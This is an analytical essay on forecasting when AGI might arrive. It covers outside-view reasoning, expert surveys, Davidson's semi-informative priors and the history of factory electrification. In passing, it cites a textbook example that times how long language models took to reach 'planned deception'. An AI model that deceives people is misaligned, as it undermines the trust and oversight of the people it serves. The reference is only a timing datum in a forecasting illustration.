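# What electricity, computing, robotics and AI funding can tell us about when AGI might arrive and how it might be governed

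## What is a reference class, and what exactly is being forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Estimates of when it will arrive range from "already here" to the next century, and governments, companies and investors plan around them. Some forecasters measure what current AI models can do, list what is missing and guess how long the missing parts will take. Others set those details aside and study the history of other technologies. They look at how many decades it took for electricity to change factories, how fast computing power grew, how long robots took to get from a demonstration to dependable work, how earlier investment booms ended, and how states pushed or restrained technologies they thought dangerous.

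Forecasters who reason from history must choose which past cases count as similar to AI and which event they are forecasting, but they often leave both choices unstated. "AGI arrives" can mean that one laboratory has a working system, that millions of people use it, or that the economy has visibly changed.

### The outside view

The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long the finished draft would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox estimated that about 40 percent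 had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team completed the book eight years later.

Fox himself had written down about two years, a few minutes before he recalled all this. He knew the history but had not connected it with his own forecast. His first answer took the inside view, which forecasts from the details of the case, here the chapters written, the chapters to go and a margin for error. His second took the outside view, which forecasts from the record of a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases. The inside view failed because it left out the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with the bureaucracy that delayed the team. Each was too unlikely to plan for, but something of the kind was likely to happen, as it is in projects well beyond textbooks.

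In the late 1970s Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky turned the distinction into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the distribution of outcomes within it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well intuitive estimates of that sort usually predict outcomes, and then pulls the estimate towards the class average to match:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

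Here *r* is the expected correlation between such intuitive estimates and actual outcomes. The corrected estimate equals the class average when *r* is 0 and the intuitive estimate when *r* is 1. Fox's teams that finished took about 8.5 years, the midpoint of his range, while the intuitive estimate was two. If *r* is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5), or 7.2 years. That figure covers only teams that finished, so the forecast also needs a separate probability of giving up, as 40 percent of the teams did. This is easy to forget when the cases are famous technologies, because most of those succeeded.

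A good deal of the quarrel over AGI dates is a quarrel over *r*. AI researchers think that their knowledge of the systems earns them a high value, and historians of technology doubt it. Nobody can settle the matter from past scores. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out, experts have no track record on AGI itself. (Their review comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and by its own account language models wrote most of the draft.)

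Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, made the method routine in public works. He collected the budgets and final costs of completed transport projects, worked out the distribution of overruns for each type of project, and used it to forecast overruns on new projects of that type. Under the guidance he wrote for the British Department for Transport in 2004, a rail planner who accepts a 50 percent chance of going over budget adds 40 percent to the estimate, and one who accepts only a 20 percent chance adds 57 percent. The method suits railways because many similar ones have been built and their costs were recorded. There is no such record of completed AGI projects, and the few available comparisons differ from AI in obvious ways.

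Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in his own case a fluke, and says only that a properly chosen reference class will show roughly where the answer lies. The difficulty is in choosing the class properly.

### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach named it in the twentieth. Any case has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and the outcome occurs at different rates in those classes. Fox compared the textbook team with other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. He could have compared it with university authors writing textbooks, teams working for Israeli ministries, or groups whose members met once a week and had other jobs. Each comparison would have given him a different failure rate, and no fact about the team determines which class is the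 right one. Narrowing the class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them, until only the case being forecast remains.

The possible reference classes for AI vary enormously. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, suggests the industrial and computer revolutions, other "optimization systems" such as biological evolution and economies, and fast scientific advances such as gene editing with CRISPR or mRNA vaccines. Their timescales range from a few years to hundreds of millions of years. The chapter recommends averaging three to five examples, from different classes if necessary, and using the result as a baseline.

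CeSIA's own illustration shows how much a forecast depends on the examples chosen. To estimate how quickly advanced AI might go from safe to potentially dangerous, it combines how long language models took to get from basic text to planned deception, how long nuclear technology took to pass from peaceful to military use, and how long CRISPR took to get from the laboratory to wide use. Together these "might suggest" two to five years. But the chapter gives no dates for any of the three, and it has the nuclear sequence backwards, since the United States dropped atomic bombs nine years before any reactor fed a power grid. Averaging the examples doesn't correct for a badly chosen one and makes it harder to notice.

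A more useful test is whether the thing that set the pace in the old case also operates in the new one. If factories were slow to profit from electricity because owners had to rebuild them, then the comparison holds for AI only to the extent that firms must reorganize to use it. Sarma and colleagues observe that AGI is unprecedented, which limits the value of historical analogies. That is a good reason not to infer a date for AGI from the date of anything else. It is a weaker objection to comparing parts of AGI's development, because the chips, power stations, investors and customers that its developers need all have histories.

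### How far the definition moves the date

Even a perfect reference class is of little use until the forecaster has defined the event being forecast. Sarma and colleagues collect eight families of AGI definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors instead require the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten domains borrowed from psychometrics, and they score GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

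Under a loose enough definition, AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes an October 2026 poll in which 22.3 percent of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already exists. The poll asked about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is small, and "a wide range" is a much lower bar than "virtually any", but the answer is defensible given the question.

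The best evidence of how wording affects forecasts comes from a far larger survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025). In October 2023, they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average crossed 50 percent in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

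Survey forecasts of when machines will beat people at every task have never been close to forecasts of when machines will be able to do every job. They ought to be close, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. The figures below for 2016, 2022 and 2023 come from Grace and colleagues. Those for a fourth round, run by the same survey project in December 2024 and published in September 2026, come from the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

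| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But this conflicts with the questionnaire, where both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause, but they note two differences between the questions that might matter. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And the question about occupations came last in a series, after respondents had dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and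 had then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job could plausibly have led them to give a later date for all occupations, though nobody has shown that it did.

The form of the question also affects the forecast. The 50 percent point for every task was 17 years away when the researchers named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named the year and asked for a probability.

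One response is to pool the answers to the two questions, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) does. This gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. That range probably reflects what the respondents believe better than either headline year does, but it is so wide that almost any historical comparison would fit inside it.

AGI, as defined in the opening paragraph, is easier to achieve than either of the survey's targets. Machines need only match people, whereas the survey requires them to do better, and they need only do cognitive work, while the survey's "every task" includes physical jobs such as wiring a house. Anyone who accepts 2042 for every task should therefore expect AGI by then. But the 2042 date is open to question, because only about 10 percent of the people invited to the 2024 round replied. According to Portfolio,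 the survey's organisers also think that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the sample was drawn.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

All of these survey dates concern when the machines will be feasible, not when people will use them or when that use will affect wages or output. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A *capability exists* once any system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. *Operational deployment* comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability, before it has broad effects on society. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably and significantly affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect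 on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

The boundaries between these stages can be blurry. Tests can show that a system performs a narrow task, but broad competence is hard to verify in a laboratory, so people may argue for years over whether the capability already exists. A company may also keep a finished system in-house for legal or strategic reasons. The intervals between stages can also shrink. Software reaches users over the internet almost at once, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike a dynamo, could help with its own deployment.

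Still, the stages clarify what each historical comparison can help forecast. Electrification is relevant to deployment and transformation. American manufacturing waited two to four decades for the productivity gains, but generators and motors already worked when that wait began, so its length can't help predict when a new capability will first exist. Computing power and funding are relevant to capability, because developers use both to build and train systems. Robotics is relevant to capability and deployment, because its engineers have struggled both to get machines to do a task at all and to get them to do it reliably outside the laboratory. Government action can shift any of the three dates.

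People confuse the invention of a technology with its transformation of the economy. Electricity took decades to transform the economy after it was invented, but that delay doesn't show that the invention of AGI is decades away. Nor does fast growth in computing power show that the economy will be unrecognisable in a few years, because AI would still have to be deployed.

### General-purpose technologies

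Economists who compare AI with electricity usually treat both as general-purpose technologies. The definition goes back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, which set three criteria. The technology must be pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it as an input. It must have scope for improvement, meaning that it keeps getting better and cheaper long after its introduction. It must also have what they called innovational complementarity, meaning that it makes research and invention more productive in the sectors that use it, as the electric motor did for the people who designed machine tools and factory layouts.

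The last criterion matters most for forecasting. Motor makers gain from better factory designs and factory designers gain from better motors, but neither captures the full benefit it creates for the other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that both will tend to invest too little and too late. We should therefore expect a slow start even from a technology that later has very large effects, and a disappointing first decade is poor evidence that those effects will never come.

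AGI would meet the test of pervasiveness almost by definition, since every sector involves cognitive work. But economists call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread through the economy, so this reference class contains no failures, whereas Fox could count the curriculum teams that gave up. The class can suggest how long successful technologies took to pay off, but not how likely a promising one is to do so.

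## How can the record of other technologies be turned into a probability of AGI by a given year?

No one has yet built AGI, so a forecaster who wants to derive a probability from history has to start with how many years people have tried and failed. The forecaster also has to estimate how hard the task looked at the start, using cases that are only loosely comparable.

The fullest formal attempt is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began with a workshop at Dartmouth College. Each year this person hears how many researchers and how much computation went into AI, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. He chose that year to compare his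 figure with a 2016 estimate by the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, who gave transformative AI a better than 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. Davidson's forecast covers when the capability first exists, not its deployment or economic effects.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematics starts with a puzzle from Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of *N* days so far. How likely is it to rise tomorrow? The share of successes is 100 percent, but three sunrises don't justify certainty. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, treated all values of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset, and revised them as the days passed. The answer comes out as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the first day:

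chance of success on the next trial = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

For AGI, each year is a trial, and all 64 trials from 1957 to 2020 failed, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 was also a failure, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance of sixteen more failures, from 2021 to 2036, is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80 percent. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 20 percent.

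The same rule gives implausibly high odds for 1956, even though the figure here looks sensible. With no trials yet, the scientists at Dartmouth should have put the probability of AGI at 50 percent within a year and 91 percent within ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that quickly, but Laplace's rule ignores everything known about research. Davidson notes in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* that it would give the same odds for touching a goat as for building a ladder to the moon.

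The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with monthly ones. The forecast for 2036 stays near 20 percent either way, because by 2020 the failures make up most of the sum. That forecast is still too high, because a starting probability of 50 percent ignores the difficulty of the task, which was a reason for doubt before any attempt had failed.

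### The general rule

Davidson keeps Laplace's method and lets the forecaster choose the starting point. The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance one would have given AGI in the first year of effort, before seeing any failures. The number of virtual successes, *v*, sets how fast repeated failure lowers the estimate. After *n* failures:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*/*v*)

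Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1. If *f* is 1/300 instead, the chance falls to 1/364 after 64 failures. Six decades of failure therefore change little for someone who expected AGI to take centuries, whereas the same 64 failures cut Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/66.

When *v* is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials has a simple form:

*k* / (1/*f* + *n* + *k* − 1)

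The probability of success therefore reaches 50% after 1/*f* − 1 trials, where *f* is the first-trial probability. If *f* is 1/300, someone in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2255.

The number of virtual successes, *v*, determines how much the estimate falls after repeated failure. Suppose *f* is 1/100 and a century of work fails. With ten virtual successes, the estimate falls only to 1/110. With 0.1, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson finds both reactions unreasonable. If the true annual chance were 1/100, a hundred straight failures would happen about 37 percent of the time, so they are mildly surprising and should lower the estimate somewhat. He settles on *v* = 1 and treats 0.5 as a fair alternative. When *f* is 1/300, switching from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 2036 figure from 4.2 to 3.6 percent, so the result depends mostly on *f*.

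### Four reference classes

Davidson uses four reference classes from the record of other technologies to limit *f*, counting each calendar year from 1956 as a trial.

| Reference class | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | at least 1% | at least 7% | most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | at most 9% | at most 33% | some |
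| Other transformative technologies that fields are now pursuing | at most 9% | at most 33% | little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | least |

Research fields have often reached very ambitious goals within decades. Physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 the United States had an atomic bomb. Nobody had managed controlled powered flight in 1900, and by 1969 people had walked on the moon. Davidson lists eleven such advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. AGI is the declared goal of a well-funded field, and most experts think it possible, so he gives it at least a 5 percent chance of being achieved in the first fifty years of effort. That makes *f* at least about 1/1000.

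But all eleven cases are successes, and nobody has compiled a comparable list of ambitious fields that failed. Davidson acknowledges this bias and tries to allow for it in a "conservative" estimate of 1/300, but the size of the adjustment is a guess.

The class of transformative technologies moves the estimate in the opposite direction. Davidson counts two cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two in 10,000 years would suggest a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year, but he argues that such events are more likely when technology advances faster, and it advances far faster in modern times than it did in ancient ones. He therefore puts the chance of a transformative development in 1957 between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one possible development of this kind, so its chance should be no higher, and he takes 1/100 as a ceiling. Weighting years by technological progress is reasonable, but it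 raises the estimate at least 38-fold, and there are only two cases to test it on.

The class of technologies that other fields are now pursuing guards against overconfidence. If AGI deserves a fair chance because a scientific field is working on it, so do the other ambitious goals of science. Davidson supposes that fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them on average to arrive in a decade, which again caps *f* at about 1/100. The mathematical class has the best data. AI Impacts, a research group, studied how long notable conjectures took to resolve and found that an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. But this class gets the least weight, because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

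Davidson does not combine the four by formula. The historical cases constrain his estimate but don't determine it. He favours a range for *f* from 1/1000 to 1/100 and, if pressed for one number, 1/300, "perhaps higher". A value of 1/300 gives a 4 percent probability of AGI by 2036 and 18 percent by 2100, while the full range gives 1 to 9 percent and 7 to 33 percent. He adds that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

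### Counting researchers and compute instead of years

The calendar version gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, though far more people and computing power went into AI in 2020. Davidson therefore defines a trial in two other ways.

One is a fixed percentage increase in all the researcher-years spent on AI to date. He uses percentages because of a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

yearly gain in technology = δ × *L* × *A*^φ

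Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier progress makes later work easier and negative if it makes later work harder. Data on twentieth-century research support a φ below 1, in which case each 1 percent added to total researcher-years raises *A* by a fixed percentage, about 2 percent when φ is 0.5. Davidson then assumes that each of these increases in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This assumption suits a forecaster who is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required.

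An ordinary research field grows by about 4 percent a year, so he counts each 4 percent of growth as one trial and keeps *f* at 1/300. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers, his preferred measure, was growing by about 11 percent a year, or roughly two and a half trials a year. About 160 trials had failed by 2020, and about 40 more would follow by 2036. The formula gives 40 / (300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8 percent.

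His other alternative is a percentage increase in the most compute (calculation) anyone has used to develop a single AI system. The historical classes don't help directly here, because nobody recorded the compute behind antibiotics or aircraft. He finds a first probability in two ways.

The more straightforward way is to convert compute into research. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. The compute needed therefore halved about five and a half times while total AI researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson concludes that a 1 percent increase in research has about the same effect as a 5 percent increase in compute. If a 4 percent increase in research counts as one trial, so does a 20 percent increase in compute, and *f* stays at 1/300.

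The count starts from the amount of compute one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on compute to train its language model GPT-3. Together these changes amount to about 220 successive 20 percent increases in compute, each counted as one trial. For 2036 Davidson assumed that compute would be another hundred times cheaper and, in his central case, that the largest training run would cost $1 billion. That adds about 55 trials and gives a probability of 55 / (300 + 220 + 55 − 1), or 9.6 percent, close to the roughly 10 percent Davidson reports for this method.

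Davidson's other way of choosing *f* starts from the human brain. His colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second might match what a brain does, which comes to about 10^24 FLOP over thirty years. Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed 10^41 FLOP. In one variant, Davidson assumes a 50 percent chance that AGI will exist by the time a single system has used the lifetime amount. In another, he assumes the same chance at the evolutionary amount. Either assumption determines *f*, because the chance of success reaches 50 percent after 1/*f* − 1 trials.

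The evolutionary variant has by far the more distant target, yet it yields about 17 percent by 2036 because it leaves out all the failures before AI systems reached 10^21 FLOP. It rules out AGI below that scale, which is enough to run a brain for two weeks while developers fix its faults. Davidson admits that brain comparisons depart somewhat from the spirit of an outside view. He averages them with the conversion method and gets 15 percent.

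He combines the versions based on calendar years, researcher-years and compute by giving each a starting weight of 30 percent, and leaves 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights for the failure to develop AGI by 2020. If one version had put the chance of no AGI by then at 50 percent and another at 25 percent, the failure doubles the weight of the first relative to the second.

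| Version | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, by 2036 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years, by 2036 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute, by 2036 | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined, by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Combined, by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

In the combined forecast, the probability of AGI reaches 10 percent in about 2044 and 50 percent after 2100, according to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide from the research institute Epoch AI. The record of other technologies accounts for only about half of the headline 8 percent. The rest comes from the rapid growth of AI research and computing.

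### The same calculation in 2026

Six of the sixteen years have now passed. I calculated the right-hand column below using the calendar-year rule; Davidson did not publish these figures. Counting 2026 as a failure brings the total to 70 failures and leaves ten trials, from 2027 to 2036.

| First-trial probability | 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures | 2027 to 2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
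| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Every figure falls by three-eighths because ten trials remain instead of sixteen and the formula's denominator is unchanged. With *f* at 1/300, almost all of the drop comes from having less time left rather than from the six extra failures. Treating those years as failures is also a judgement. The researchers who said in the October 2026 poll that AGI already exists would dispute it, though on a looser definition than Davidson's.

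The compute version of Davidson's estimate needs new spending assumptions as well as new dates, because spending has grown faster than he assumed. Steady growth from $4.6 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2036 means about 40 percent a year, which would bring the cost of the largest training run to $100 million in 2029. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. In Davidson's cautious scenario, the largest run would not reach $100 million until 2036, so developers passed that amount at least thirteen years early.

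A forecast made in 2021 rises if spending is expected to grow faster. Davidson's compute-based estimate goes from 11 to 20 percent when he raises the assumed 2036 budget from $100 million to $100 billion. In a forecast made in 2026, the growth that has already happened counts as trials that failed to produce AGI, and only future growth can raise the estimate.

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run has grown a hundredfold since GPT-3 and will grow another hundredfold by 2036. The conversion method then gives a 4.4 percent chance of AGI in the remaining years. If past growth was instead a thousandfold, the chance barely changes, to 4.3 percent. If future growth is also a thousandfold, it rises to 6.4 percent. The overshoot therefore matters mainly as a sign of future growth, and it would slightly lower the chance of AGI by 2036 if developers were about to run short of money,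 chips or electricity.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can say when the first trial took place. The first digital computer dates from 1945, philosophers were trying to represent rational thought in symbols by about 1650, and people have been automating their work since antiquity. If every year since 5000 BC counts as a full failed trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to about 0.2 percent, however optimistic the forecaster was initially. Davidson answers that an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one, because technology was changing slowly. The whole period before 1956 then counts as 139 to 220 trials, depending on whether he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. With *f* at 1/300, this lowers the 2036 figure only from 4.2 to about 3 percent. His reply works because a forecaster who starts with a low *f* learns little from failure,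 whenever the count begins.

A more damaging objection is that the simple rule treats research as a series of identical draws, when research accumulates and some results have to come before others. The rule makes AGI more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year, which is implausible. Davidson concedes that the assumption is unrealistic and discusses it at length in his reply to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He also tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements or a sequence of steps. These give very low chances in the early years. But when he sets them to give the same chance over the first century as the simple rule, their estimates after about fifty years are within a factor of two of the rule's. For instance, requiring two achievements instead of one raises the 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent.

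The agreement holds only for someone who has no idea how many steps remain. Suppose we know that three independent problems are still open after 64 years, and we give each Laplace's generous 20 percent chance of being solved by 2036. The chance of solving all three by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Davidson's reply defends the model only when forecasters ignore the current state of AI, which most people who forecast AGI take into account.

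Epoch AI notes that the conclusions depend very heavily on the choice of reference classes. Reviewers proposed others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, and the time between an idea and its realization, as from Charles Babbage's calculating engines to Alan Turing's work. Davidson says he isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would suggest. The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions up front, with papers that scatter them throughout and force readers to dig. Davidson did publish an online tool that lets readers enter their own inputs, which makes it easy to see how each assumption affects the result.

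Another reviewer was uneasy about expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias may both give heads a probability of one half, though the first knows much more. Davidson's range of 1 to 18 percent and his weighting of several versions convey some of that difference, but his headline figure of 8 percent conveys none.

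Testing the method on past technologies would help most. Davidson suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, applying the method to them and checking whether the resulting probabilities match what happened. He had not done this when he published. Without such a test, the method has no track record, and its probabilities are opinions, though reached systematically.

The model's largest omission is that it deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, which Davidson grants is the most important evidence for some people. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because no AI system came close to people at running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. He showed that correcting for this by ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent.

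Newer evidence on capabilities points the other way. GPT-5, for instance, scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and his co-authors. Davidson's calendar version counts each year between those two systems as a failure, with the same weight as a year in an AI winter, when funding had collapsed after disappointed hopes.

### What the model is still good for

Davidson says this kind of forecast isn't useful when the evidence it excludes is reliable and informative. For example, base rates are a poor way to estimate the date of the next iPhone once Apple has announced it. He also doesn't recommend the method when people can measure progress towards the goal and extrapolate, as engineers long did with the number of transistors on a chip. AI in 2026 only partly meets that condition, because there are plenty of measurements of what systems can do but no agreed measure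 of how far they are from AGI. Those measurements are still informative enough to make 8 percent, or any updated version of it, a poor final answer.

The model is still a good reply to the argument that AGI must be far off because people have failed to build it for seventy years. With *f* at 1/300, those seventy failures lower the annual chance only to 1/370, a cut of about a fifth. The failures alone can't justify putting AGI by 2036 at 1 percent. Someone who gives that estimate must either have thought from the beginning that AGI would take something like a thousand years, or be relying on a view about present AI systems, which they should defend directly. The failures do rule out high estimates in the calendar version with one virtual success, where the probability of AGI by 2036 is now at most about 12 percent, however high the first-trial probability.

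The model also supplies starting odds, which show how strong the evidence from AI systems must be to justify a higher probability. A probability of 4.6 percent is odds of about 1 to 21. A forecaster who starts there and ends at 50 percent is claiming that the evidence gathered since is 21 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The factor is 37 for a forecaster who starts from the updated calendar version's 2.6 percent. Four or five independent clues, each favouring early AGI by two to one, would supply the factor of 21. Benchmark results are not independent, because the same few models produce most of them, so a forecaster would need many more than five.

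## Why did electricity take decades to raise productivity?

Davidson's method concerns the invention of AGI, while the history of factory electrification concerns the wait between an invention and its economic gains. American manufacturers probably first ran machinery on electric motors in 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Economists disagree about what caused the delay. For AGI, the causes of the delay matter more than its length, because some of those causes may not recur.

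### From the lamp to the factory motor

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He measured it from the electric lamp of 1879 and the central power station of 1881. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied only about 5 percent of the power that turned factory machinery, and they took two more decades to reach half.

Part of the early delay was technical, as Devine recounts in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Most electric motors had less than one horsepower until 1885, when Frank Sprague introduced reliable larger ones. By 1889 American factories had just over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about a quarter of 1 percent of their total horsepower. Thomas Edison's stations also supplied direct current, which was expensive to send far. Nikola Tesla invented a motor for alternating current in 1888, and Westinghouse began selling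 it in 1892. After the first generators at Niagara Falls went into service in 1895, utilities increasingly supplied alternating current, and long-distance transmission became economical.

The table combines Devine's figures for motors with productivity indexes by the economist John Kendrick, with 1899 set to 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
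|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

(Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, gives a higher starting share, 10 percent in 1900, but a similar 80 percent for 1930.)

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of the power that drove factory machinery, yet output per hour had grown by only 12 percent over the previous ten years, slightly less than in the decade before. Each unit of capital produced 30 percent less than in 1899. Someone looking at these figures in 1919 would have seen no sign that electrification was raising productivity. Over the next decade, output per hour rose by 72 percent.

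### One engine, then many motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Belts between floors ran through holes that could let fire spread. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

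Factory owners at first used electricity only to replace the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The mill now got its power from a dam upriver, but its layout and routines stayed the same.

In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short line shaft. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 shops. A department could now run alone at night, and a breakdown in one department didn't stop the others. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so saving a quarter of it lowered the cost of a product by less than 1 percent.

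The larger gains came when manufacturers put a motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive. It usually cost more to install than group drive because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load, while a shared motor only had to meet the average load of its group. The individual motors' combined capacity was often five to seven times that of the shared motor. But without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building and put skylights in the roof. David and Wright explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that factories could also spread out on a single storey, where materials moved faster and managers could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

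In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers, many of whom said electric drive had raised their output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He received the reports through engineering societies, where enthusiasts were probably over-represented, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Still, such gains help explain why the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

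### Why owners waited

Engineers were discussing most of these advantages by 1901, about two decades before unit drive became common. Many owners had a good reason to wait, which was that they already had a working factory. The money spent on an old plant is gone whether or not the owner keeps using it, so replacement pays only when

running cost of old plant > running cost of new plant + yearly cost of the capital for the new plant

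If an old plant costs $90 to run per unit of output, and a new one would cost $75 to run plus $20 for capital, the owner should keep the old plant, even though anyone building from scratch should choose the new design. This fits Devine's finding that utilities had more success selling electric drive to firms that were putting up new buildings. Some old plants lasted a very long time, including a shoe factory in Maine that used a motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

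Electricity was also expensive or unavailable in many places. In 1909, 64 percent of factory motor capacity ran on electricity the factories generated themselves, and many small firms could not afford a power plant. Steam turbines and larger networks then made it cheaper to buy electricity. David and Wright say that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–1917, when utility rates, by then under state regulation, fell substantially relative to other prices. By 1919, purchased electricity ran 57 percent of factory motor capacity.

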